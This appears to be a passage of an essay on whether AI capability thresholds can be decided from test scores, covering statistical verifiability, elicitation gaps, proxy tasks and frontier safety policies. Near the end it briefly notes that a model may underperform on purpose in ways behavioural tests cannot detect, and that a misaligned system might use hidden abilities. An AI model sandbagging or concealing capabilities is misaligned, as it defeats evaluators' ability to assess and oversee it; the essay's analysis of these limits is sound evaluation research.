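The coin literature also covers the converse. *New coins from old, smoothly* (Holtz, Nazarov and Peres, 2008) derives from a 1994 result by Keane and O'Brien that if the chosen function always stays strictly between 0 and 1, and we also have a fair coin to toss, a procedure that is certain to stop exists exactly when the function is continuous. The paper also proves that the smoother the function is, the faster the chance of needing more than *n* tosses can shrink as *n* grows. Nacu and Peres show that if the average number of tosses is finite, the function must also have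 a limited slope, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in *p*. A developer that wants a steeper curve at the threshold value needs more runs.

Test results support a weaker guarantee than approximations to a number do. With guaranteed approximations, the comparison with tolerance can be set up never to return "crossed" below 0.45 and always to return it above 0.55. No test on random results can do this. If even one finite sequence of successes and failures makes the test return "crossed", every model with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, including those below 0.45, has some chance of producing it. The chance of wrongly returning "crossed" can be tiny, but it can't be zero for these models unless the test never returns "crossed" at all.

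### Which claims testing can verify

So far the argument has dealt only with whether *p* is above *t*. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, worked out more generally which claims about random data we can establish.

For computable numbers, confirming a claim meant never being wrong. We can't ask for this when the data are random, because a model with a success rate of 0.01 could, by extraordinary luck, complete 100 tasks out of 100. Genin and Kelly therefore allow errors but let us choose a limit on them. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if, for any limit greater than zero, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

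- If the hypothesis is false, the chance of declaring it true stays within the limit at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of declaring it true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

When a test does not declare the hypothesis true, it returns no conclusion rather than declaring the hypothesis false. A hypothesis is refutable if its opposite is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable.

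Genin and Kelly proved that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable exactly when it is open in the weak topology. The weak topology is one way to define which probability distributions are near each other. For tasks that a model either completes or fails, two distributions are near each other when their success rates are close. A hypothesis is open if, for every success rate that satisfies it, all sufficiently close success rates satisfy it too. For example, "above 0.5" is open, but "at least 0.5" is not, because it is true at 0.5 and false just below. Semi-decidable sets of numbers are open in the same sense.

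The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from a single distribution that does not change. Drawing tasks at random and running the model once on each fits this requirement. If an observation is a measurement, such as the time a model takes, and the test depends on whether it falls above or below some cut-off, the chance of landing exactly on the cut-off must also be zero, because no finite precision would reveal which side such a value was on. A task graded as pass or fail meets this second condition automatically. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) proves related results without the second condition, by allowing a test to return no verdict when the measurement is too close to the cut-off.

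A verifiable hypothesis must be open. If it weren't, some success rate would satisfy it while others, as close as we like, would not. Because the hypothesis is verifiable, a large enough sample would give us a high chance of declaring it true at the rate that satisfies it. For a fixed sample size, that chance varies continuously with the success rate, so it would be almost as high at a close enough rate where the hypothesis is false, which exceeds the limit on errors.

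This reasoning works for any limit on the error rate below 100 percent. Genin and Kelly proved that a hypothesis that is verifiable with one such limit is verifiable with every such limit. So a hypothesis that isn't open stays unverifiable even if we tolerate errors 40 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. This strongly supports carrying the mathematical result over, because it shows that the trouble with computable numbers remains when we stop insisting on certainty.

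In the other direction, Genin and Kelly give an explicit test. To verify that *p* is above *t*, we declare it true once the score exceeds *t* by at least

√(ln(π²*n*²/(6*α*))/(2*n*))

where *α* is the limit on errors. This distance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but slowly enough to keep the combined chance of a false alarm, over all sample sizes together, within *α*. With *α* at 5 percent and a threshold value of 0.5, the developer would need 76 successes out of 100, a score of about 0.533 on 10,000 tasks, or one of about 0.504 on a million. Model A, with 70 out of 100, would not have passed yet, because this test also guards against a developer that keeps adding tasks and checking the score until it gets lucky. A model with a true success rate of 0.52 is certain to pass in the end. A model at exactly 0.5 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, however long the developer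 continues.

"Strictly below *t*" is also open, and we can verify it with the same test in the other direction. "Exactly *t*" is not open, but "not exactly *t*" is, so testing can refute "exactly *t*" but never verify it. Genin and Kelly's example is the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.5. No run of balanced results, however long, establishes this, just as no run of zeros in the approximations to a number establishes that the number is zero.

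Dale (2024), in *Confirming the Null*, reaches a similar conclusion from confidence intervals. Dale counts a hypothesis as confirmed if the whole confidence interval lies inside it and refuted if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, as it was for Model B. An interval with any width cannot fit inside a single point, so no data could confirm that a success rate is exactly 0.5, though they could confirm that it lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

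Dale asks whether any data could confirm a hypothesis, whereas Genin and Kelly ask whether enough data will confirm it whenever it is true. The answers differ for the hypothesis that developers often most want to establish, that a model's success rate is at most *t* and so has not crossed the threshold. If *t* is 0.5 and a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, the interval lies well below *t*, and the data confirm the hypothesis in Dale's sense. But the hypothesis isn't open, because it also covers a model whose success rate is exactly *t*. The hypothesis is true of that model, but no test with a limit on its errors is sure to confirm it eventually.

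### No threshold inside the interval is decidable

A decidable hypothesis has to be verifiable and refutable, so both it and its opposite must be open. (A set is closed if its opposite is open, so such a hypothesis is both open and closed.) Because success rates run from 0 to 1 without a break, the only hypotheses that qualify are the one that is true of every success rate and the one that is true of none.

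If a hypothesis is true of some success rates and false of others, we can move along the interval from a rate where it is true towards one where it is false. At some point, the unbroken stretch of rates where it is true ends. If the hypothesis is true at that point, it is false at rates beyond it that are as close as we like, so the hypothesis isn't open. If it is false at that point, it is true at rates just before it, so its opposite isn't open. Either way, the hypothesis is undecidable.

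It doesn't matter where the developer puts the threshold, provided that there are success rates on both sides of it. Asking whether the model's success rate is in a band between 0.45 and 0.55 doesn't help either, because each edge of the band is another threshold. A program can decide membership in a set of real numbers only in the same two trivial cases. *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference* attributes the analogy between the deterministic problem and the statistical one to topology, rather than to logic or probability. If that is right, the halting problem was one way of proving the mathematical result, and the part of that result about missing information applies directly to evaluation data.

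The correspondence extends to the cases where we have some guarantee about the difference between the two numbers. One might object that no real model has a success rate of exactly *t*, so that the awkward case never arises. Boeken and colleagues work through three versions of the statistical problem for a coin, with a threshold value of 1/2:

- If the chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, we can limit the false alarms for every coin at or below 1/2, but we cannot limit the misses for every coin above it.
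- If we know that the chance is not exactly 1/2, we can limit wrong verdicts on both sides, as long as the test may suspend judgement. However, there is no number of tosses after which it will rarely do so for every coin, because the coin may be arbitrarily close to 1/2. If we force the test to choose between two verdicts, we lose the limit on one side or the other.
- If we know that the chance is more than some fixed distance from 1/2, a single number of tosses, chosen in advance, is enough to make both error rates as small as we like for every such coin. The test then no longer needs the option of suspending judgement.

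A promise that the success rate isn't exactly *t* therefore helps a developer with a fixed budget of runs as little as it helped a mathematician with a fixed precision. Both need the known gap to plan the comparison in advance.

| What we ask or know | Computable numbers *a* and *b* | Success rate *p* and threshold value *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | A program can confirm that *a* and *b* differ whenever they do. No program can confirm every case in which they are equal. | Testing can verify that *p* differs from *t*. It can never verify that they are equal. |
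| Sign | A program can confirm that *a* is above *b* whenever this is true. If the two are equal, the search never ends. | A test can limit false alarms for every *p* up to *t*. It then misses most models just above *t*. |
| Promised difference | The search always ends with the right answer, but no fixed precision is enough for every pair. | A test that may suspend judgement can limit wrong verdicts on both sides, but no fixed number of runs is enough for every model. |
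| Known gap | A precision chosen in advance is enough for every pair. | A number of runs chosen in advance is enough for every model, at whatever error rates above zero we choose. |

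## The case that it does not carry over

One objection is that a developer never has to compare two real numbers. A benchmark is a finite list of tasks, so the score on it is a fraction, and anyone can check whether 52/100 is greater than 1/2. One can also accept that the success rate is an unknown real number, but deny that the theorem about computable numbers explains why it is hard to compare with a threshold.

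### Thresholds defined as scores

A policy can make the comparison trivial by naming a score as its trigger. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) did this for two of its conditions for releasing a model. The model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. These conditions limit behaviour rather than ability, but a capability threshold can take the same form. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, has blanks for maximum scores on public benchmarks. If a model reaches any of those scores, the developer has to start more thorough evaluations.

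Outsiders can check rules like these, and nobody has to argue about what "significantly" means. But the rules settle only when the developer must act, and the model's ability remains as uncertain as before. The template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and therefore sets its scores conservatively. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier edition with the same MASK criterion, argues that the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also involves an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the evaluation methods were, and that judgement brings back the uncertainty that a fixed number had removed.

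Even a trigger defined as a specific score is ambiguous unless the policy also specifies which run counts. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each of 100 listed tasks, and the trigger is 51 or more successes. Each evaluation then has a 46 percent chance of meeting the trigger, so two evaluations would lead to different conclusions about half the time. The developer could average over many runs to get a stable answer, but would then be estimating a success rate again.

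The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed for both kinds of threshold. It put a model in a higher risk category if the model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. The appendix described five tasks, but called them "examples" and "placeholders" that would almost certainly change. It also described in general terms the tasks the company meant to use, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

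Commentators later disagreed about whether the 50 percent referred to a score on the five listed tasks or a success rate across all tasks of that kind. On the first reading, replacing the five tasks would change the threshold, and Anthropic would have to amend its policy. On the second, it would only change how Anthropic measured the success rate. Anthropic did replace the tasks in a later evaluation. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and that one reading would have required a policy update, and it clarified the policy.

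The choice between the two readings greatly affects the error rate. The policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the model had to pass at least half the tasks, or three of the five. A model that would pass 60 percent of all tasks of the kind described would pass two or fewer of five randomly drawn tasks in about 32 percent of evaluations, so the evaluation would miss it that often. A model that would pass 40 percent would produce a false alarm equally often. If the threshold was a score on the list, these errors don't arise, because no other tasks matter.

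A model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task, so the 50 percent was not a share of attempts either. A model that succeeds on about 7 percent of its attempts at a task has an even chance of passing it. Anthropic chose this lenient pass mark because it expected developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10 percent of the time. Someone who knew only the 50 percent figure would have badly misjudged how capable a model had to be to reach the threshold.

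### What a halting device could do for a developer

A more theoretical objection is that nothing in an evaluation resembles the halting problem. A hypothetical device that could tell whether any program halts would not help a developer with a record of 52 successes and 48 failures, because that record is not a program.

The developer does have one relevant program, the model itself, but would not need the device to analyse it. Suppose that the pool of tasks is finite, an automatic grader marks the results, and every run has a maximum length. Suppose also that a 64-bit seed, a starting number with 2⁶⁴ possible values, determines all the model's random choices. Each task then has 2⁶⁴ possible runs, and all of them stop. The model's exact success rate on the task is the share of those runs that succeed, so a program could try every seed, calculate that share and compare it with *t*. At a million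 runs per second, this would take nearly 600,000 years for a single task.

So the comparison is decidable in principle for an evaluation of this kind, and the halting problem doesn't arise. There is even a known minimum gap, because a fraction with denominator 2⁶⁴ that isn't exactly 1/2 differs from it by at least 1/2⁶⁴. But detecting such a small difference by random sampling would take something like 10³⁸ runs, far more than trying every seed. In practice the developer can run only a tiny sample, so it lacks information in the same way as somebody who sees only the first few approximations to a number.

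A program that compares two computable numbers with a known gap between them is certain to be right, whereas a sample gives only a very high probability of being right, however wide the margin. This difference in certainty doesn't help the developer, because Genin and Kelly proved that accepting errors doesn't make the threshold decidable.

### Exact equality has probability zero

A statistician might object that the proofs depend on a case that never occurs. Before testing, we can describe our uncertainty about a model's success rate with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates. If the prior is smooth, any single rate, such as exactly 0.5, has probability zero, so a test that continues until the evidence is clear would end with probability one.

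However, models can be very close to the threshold, and no fixed number of runs is enough to decide all such cases, as Boeken and colleagues showed for coins. Within an undecided band around the threshold, an evaluation cannot reach a verdict at its stated error rates. The band narrows as the developer adds tasks, but it has positive width at every sample size, so a smooth prior that allows for rates near the threshold gives the band a positive probability.

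If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to 100 out of 100. The 95 percent Wilson interval contains 0.5 for the 19 scores from 41 to 59, so the developer has a 19 percent chance of ending without a verdict. That chance falls to 2 percent with 10,000 tasks and to 0.2 percent with a million.

That prior favours the objection. A developer is most likely to need a careful evaluation when its previous model was just below the threshold and the new one is slightly better. If we instead use a uniform prior on success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, an evaluation with 100 tasks would end without a verdict about 77 percent of the time.

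With the first prior, a test that continues until the evidence is clear and keeps both error rates low ends with probability one, but the average number of runs it needs across all models is infinite. Halving the margin multiplies the average number of runs by roughly four or more, but only halves the chance that a model is that close to the threshold. Models with margins between 0.005 and 0.01 therefore add about twice as much to the overall average as those between 0.01 and 0.02, and the contribution doubles again with each further halving.

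### Right in the end, without knowing when

So far, a test has had to stop to count as successful. We could instead let the developer give a provisional answer after every run, and require only that the answers be right from some point on.

Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, showed how much this relaxation allows. We toss a coin with an unknown chance *p* of heads, and after each toss we guess whether *p* is rational (a fraction of two whole numbers) or irrational. Cover found a rule that, with probability one, makes only finitely many mistakes, even though the share of heads is always a fraction and any interval around it contains both kinds of number. The rule works for every rational *p* and for every irrational *p* outside an exceptional set, which a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of belonging to.

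The rule works as follows:

1. Put all the fractions from 0 to 1 in a numbered list, with the simplest first.
2. At times fixed in advance, which get further and further apart, draw an interval around the share of heads. Make the interval narrower each time.
3. Find the first fraction in the list that lies inside the interval. If its position in the list is within a certain limit, answer "rational", and otherwise answer "irrational". Raise the limit each time, but slowly compared with how fast the interval shrinks.

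Suppose *p* is 1/7, which is 18th in Cover's list. Once the interval is narrow enough to exclude the 17 earlier fractions, the first match stays at 18 while the limit keeps rising, so the answer remains "rational". If *p* is irrational, the interval eventually excludes each simple fraction, and the first match usually moves down the list faster than the limit rises. Cover also tried a version of the rule on numbers revealed one decimal digit at a time. For 1/7, the answer was wrongly "irrational" after one digit but "rational" after five. For *e*/10, it was "rational" after one digit and "irrational" after five.

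Cover's rule gives us no way to know when to stop, since we cannot know "at what time we have made our last mistake". Cover considered this a characteristic of the problem, not a fault of the test. He intended the test for a physicist who acts on the best current theory while research continues.

Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended the construction to some sets that are too large to put in a numbered list, and Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, gave a general condition for when such rules exist. Boeken and colleagues explain that each of the two competing hypotheses has to be a countable union of closed sets, meaning a numbered list of closed sets combined into one. A threshold meets this condition because "at most *t*" is closed and "above *t*" combines the closed sets "at least *t* + 0.1", "at least *t* + 0.01" and so on. The set of irrational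 numbers doesn't meet it, so Cover's rule had to have some exceptions.

For a threshold, we can write down a simple rule that has none. After *n* runs, answer "above" if the score exceeds *t* by more than

√((ln *n*)/*n*)

and "not above" otherwise. With a threshold value of 0.5, the rule requires these scores:

| Runs | Score required for "above" | Limit on the chance of a false "above" |
|---|---|---|
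| 100 | more than 0.715 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.530 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | more than 0.504 | 1 in a trillion |

The proof that this rule makes only finitely many mistakes uses two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a score from *n* independent runs exceeds the success rate by *d* or more to e^(−2*nd*²), and the same limit holds for falling short by *d* or more. The Borel-Cantelli lemma guarantees that, with probability one, only finitely many events in an infinite sequence happen if their probabilities add up to a finite total. The events don't have to be independent, which matters here because each answer reuses all the earlier results.

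**If *p* is at or below *t***, the answer after *n* runs is wrong only if the score exceeds *p* by more than √((ln *n*)/*n*). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−2 ln *n*), which is 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite (about 1.64), so the rule makes only finitely many mistakes.

**If *p* is above *t* by a margin *m***, the excess the rule requires eventually falls below *m*/2 and stays there. From then on, the answer is wrong only if the score is at least *m*/2 below *p*, which has a chance of at most e^(−*nm*²/2). These chances also have a finite sum, so the rule again makes only finitely many mistakes.

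The rule therefore eventually gives the right answer for every success rate, but there is no way to tell from the runs when its answer has become final. For a model with a success rate of 0.51, the required excess falls to 0.01 only after about 117,000 runs, and until then the answer is usually "not above". For a model at 0.501, the required excess has to fall to 0.001, which takes about 17 million runs. A developer that keeps getting "not above" can't tell whether the model is at the threshold or slightly over it.

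An answer of "above" is more informative. If *p* is at or below *t*, the chances of a false "above" at all sample sizes beyond 1,000 add up to less than 1 in 1,000. We can't give a similar figure for "not above" without knowing the margin. The rule is almost the same as Genin and Kelly's test for verifying that *p* is above *t*. The main difference is that the rule answers "not above" where their test returns no conclusion. This makes the rule eventually right about a model exactly at the threshold, but nobody can name a date by which its answer will be reliable. A developer can't take back a model's published weights the way a physicist can later revise a theory.

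The same relaxation also works for computable numbers. In separate papers in 1965, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam studied programs that may change their answers. Such a program decides a question in the limit if, for every input, it changes its answer only finitely many times and its last answer is right. A program can decide the halting problem in the limit by running the program it is given, outputting "never stops" at first, and changing its output to "stops" if that program stops. To decide whether two computable numbers are equal, it outputs "equal" until their intervals no longer overlap, then changes its output to "not equal".

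Decidability in the limit therefore doesn't distinguish test scores from computable numbers. Genin and Kelly proved that the condition about countable unions of closed sets applies both to evidence that rules possibilities out and to random samples. However, the programs for halting and equality change their answers at most once, while the rule for test scores may change its answer any finite number of times.

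### The obstacle that remains

Cover's paper also includes a problem that has both obstacles. Suppose we want to find out whether a physical constant, which we can measure more and more precisely, is a computable number. The programs that compute such numbers can be arranged in a list, so a rule of Cover's kind exists. But using it means finding the first number in the list that fits the measurements, and Cover notes that no program can do this in general, even with perfect data. Cover's remedy was to use a smaller set of numbers that a program can search, which still contains almost any number we can think of.

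A developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold needs no such search. It only has to count successes and compare the total with a cut-off, so the halting problem is no obstacle to this kind of evaluation. The topological obstacle remains, because a success rate slightly above the threshold and one slightly below it produce almost the same results in any fixed number of runs. Faster computation helps only if the developer uses it to collect more results, and the number needed depends on how far the success rate is from the threshold.

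## The case that more samples miss the main uncertainty

A score can be far from the threshold, with a narrow confidence interval, and still lead to the wrong verdict. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the first results on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

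If the first team had run 10,000 such tasks and the model had completed 500, the 95 percent interval would have been 4.6 to 5.4 percent. That would be a precise estimate of the model's success rate with the first team's software, but it would not account for the possibility that other software could raise the rate to 71 percent.

### Approaching a maximum from below

Suppose a policy defines a capability as the best success rate anyone could get from the model, with any prompt, tools or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A tester tries several methods and records the highest success rate. Even if the tester ran each method enough times to eliminate sampling error, that rate would only be a lower bound, because an untried method might do better, and the results wouldn't show by how much.

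Some numbers have the same problem. A program approximates a number from below if it outputs an endless sequence of fractions that never decreases and converges to the number, with no guarantee about the remaining error. In 1949 Ernst Specker showed that such a number need not be computable. For example, suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them side by side, and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total when program *k* halts. The total never exceeds 1, so it converges to some number *s*. If we could compute *s* with guaranteed error limits, we could tell when the total had come within 2⁻ᵏ of it. If program *k* were still running then, it would never halt, because halting would push the total past *s*. We could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so *s* is not computable.

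A known gap was enough to make computable numbers comparable, but it doesn't help with numbers that we can approximate only from below. Let the threshold *t* be 0.5, and suppose we have a guarantee that the number in question is at least *d* = 0.1 away from it. Take any program M and define *x* as follows:

- *x* = *t* − *d* = 0.4 if M never halts
- *x* = *t* + *d* = 0.6 if M halts

To approximate *x* from below, we run M and output 0.4 at every step until it halts, then 0.6 from then on. The outputs never decrease, and they converge to *x*, which is exactly 0.1 from the threshold of 0.5, as guaranteed. But *x* is above 0.5 exactly when M halts, so a program that could always determine which side *x* is on would solve the halting problem. The argument works for any *d* greater than zero, so a wider gap doesn't help.

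The verdict "crossed" is still semi-decidable. If a number is above 0.5, its approximations from below eventually pass 0.5, and we can then be certain it has crossed. But no program can confirm "not crossed" in every case where it is true. If one could, we could decide whether M halts by running that program on *x* alongside M and seeing which stopped first. Approximations with an error limit would settle both cases immediately, because any fraction within 1/16 of *x* is below 0.47 if *x* is 0.4 and above 0.53 if *x* is 0.6.

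A tester who has tried fifty elicitation methods without getting a score above 0.4 can't rule out that the next will give 0.6. Trying every prompt up to a given length is possible in principle but not in practice. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and fine-tuning adds more. The tester therefore can't put a limit on the error, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of a model's ability.

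An upper bound therefore needs a further assumption. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, for example, extrapolates capability trends to put an upper limit on the risks from another six months of development, assuming the trends don't break. A model may also underperform on purpose, and Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

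### Naming the attacker and the budget

Developers can avoid this problem by defining the capability more narrowly, for example as how often the model completes a task when a person of stated skill uses it with stated tools and a stated amount of compute. This is an ordinary success rate, so runs can bound it from above as well as below, and the methods for a known margin apply again.

The narrower definition also fits the purpose of many thresholds. CSIS points out that the same model creates very different risks for a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, because each starts with different resources. It recommends testing what each can achieve with and without the model. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers need to consider only what people can get out of the model. The testers must then be better than attackers at drawing out its capabilities. They may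 have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they lose it if attackers obtain the weights.

A budget may allow for several methods. If there are ten known methods, the tester can estimate the success rate of each, so estimating the highest rate is again a matter of running enough tasks. But the highest of the ten scores tends to overestimate that rate. If every method had a success rate of 0.5 and the tester ran each on its own 100 tasks, the highest score would average about 0.58. Running the top-scoring method again on new tasks corrects for this.

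Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, its researchers simulated a strong attacker by fine-tuning the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which is below the company's "High" level in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release.

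Such a test measures what an attacker could do with the methods the testers used. It leaves out attackers with more money or skill, and methods nobody has invented yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment. As long as a developer controls access to a model, the developer can retest it when a better method appears and tighten its safeguards.

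The definition also works less well when the concern is a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart note that a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, might use abilities that human testers had failed to find. In that case, it would not be right to specify any human attacker's budget.

### How much added effort raises scores

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the choice of budget can matter enormously or hardly at all. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. The budget covers all the text that a model reads and writes during an attempt. The table gives the average gains:

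| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
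| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the first two averages had a reported spread of 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million increased success rates on those benchmarks by about 25 percent.

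On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the budget by more than 600 barely changed the result, but allowing the models to submit more than one answer and crediting the best raised performance by 14 points over the first submission. Other methods can therefore elicit more from a model even after its performance plateaus on one measure of effort.

In cybersecurity, performance may not plateau at all as the token budget grows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks and found that performance kept rising by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by a fixed factor. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget is most likely to run out on the longest tasks, so it can make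 a model look unable to do the tasks that matter most for a threshold.

A larger budget isn't enough if the model fails to use it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro up to 2,000 turns on each of 21 tasks in exploiting known software flaws. The score, which gives credit for intermediate steps, was 32.4 percent under the benchmark's original rules, 53.3 percent when runs continued past the point where the model would have stopped, and 67.0 percent when the continued runs were also managed better. The maximum number of turns was the same throughout, so if the threshold had been 50 percent, the verdict would have depended on how the testers managed the runs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 33 percent with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation on a set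 of software problems.

These gains from better elicitation are large compared with sampling error. For a success rate near 0.5, the 95 percent interval extends about 12 points either side of the score with 67 tasks, and about 1 point with 10,000. If better elicitation would add 12 points, missing that gain causes more error than sampling once a developer has run more than about 67 tasks. Sampling error is still larger with only five tasks, or on a benchmark where elicitation effort makes little difference.

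A score can't be compared with any attacker's budget without a description of the elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that such a score applies to only one testing configuration. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but they found that only 21 percent of the full papers they examined on these models disclosed whether that feature was on. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of computing budgets and treating a score that is still rising at the largest budget as a lower bound.

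### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Even perfect elicitation would show only how well the model does on the proxy, the safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. A high score may overstate the danger, as with the virus protocols. A restricted test may also understate it, because real situations can allow approaches the testers never considered, as Barnett and Thiergart note.

Suppose biologists are confident that the success rate on the real task is within 0.10 of the success rate on the proxy, and the threshold for the real task is 0.5. If the proxy rate is 0.55, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, so we can't tell which side of the threshold it is on, even if we know the proxy rate exactly. We can conclude "crossed" only if the proxy rate is above 0.6, and "not crossed" only if it is below 0.4.

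Sampling error comes on top of this. The next table shows which scores would give no verdict, using the 95 percent Wilson interval:

| Tasks | No verdict, if the proxy is perfect | No verdict, if the proxy may be off by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.402 to 0.598 | 0.304 to 0.696 |
| 10,000 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.390 to 0.610 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.399 to 0.601 |

The proxy error adds about 0.2 to the width of the range in every row. More tasks shrink the sampling error towards zero, but the undecided band can't become narrower than 0.2. A score of 0.55 on 10,000 tasks would be decisive with a perfect proxy, but with this one the real success rate could still be as low as 0.44.

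Elicitation error widens the band on one side only. If the tester believes a stated attacker could raise the success rate by as much as 0.12, the evidence needed for "crossed" stays the same, because better elicitation can't undo a success. The verdict "not crossed" would require a proxy rate below 0.28 instead of 0.4.

Further runs on the proxy can't establish the 0.10 limit on proxy error. Researchers can check a proxy against something closer to the real task, as in the laboratory trial with 153 participants. Without a limit on the proxy error, even a perfect score on the proxy doesn't establish a success rate on the dangerous task itself.

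Distances on a proxy scale can be misleading too. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes on the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that measured its margin as a multiple of human time could badly misjudge how much its model must improve to reach the threshold.

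### When the test is too easy

A test is saturated when models complete nearly all of its tasks. If a model completes 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval puts its success rate above 0.96, and 10,000 out of 10,000 would put it above 0.999. Both results apply only to tasks as hard as those in the test, so if the threshold concerns harder tasks, neither shows whether the model has reached it.

Saturation matters especially for the easy tests that developers use to rule a capability out. Once a model passes them, the developer loses its evidence that the model is below the threshold without gaining much evidence that the model has crossed it.

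*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had only 19 tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Thresholds of one working day and one working week would both fall inside that interval.

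AISI's cybersecurity tests ran into the same difficulty. Their longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute as saying that, without the limit, success rates would be so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". AISI could either keep the limit and publish a number that understated the models' ability, or remove it and be unable to calculate one. Running the same tasks more times would not have helped, because AISI needed longer tasks.

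Writing such tasks takes time, and someone also has to establish how long people take to complete them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Thresholds in words

The analysis so far assumed that *t* was a number and not a phrase such as "significantly help". Suppose reasonable readers of a policy would put its threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A model with a success rate of exactly 0.5 has then crossed the threshold on some readings and not on others. Even if we knew everything about the model, we could not give a verdict that all these readers would accept.

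This widens the undecided band as much as a proxy error of 0.10 would, and the two effects add together. With both, the proxy rate would have to be above 0.7 for a verdict of "crossed" on every reading, or below 0.3 for "not crossed". The band would be at least 0.4 wide, even with unlimited runs.

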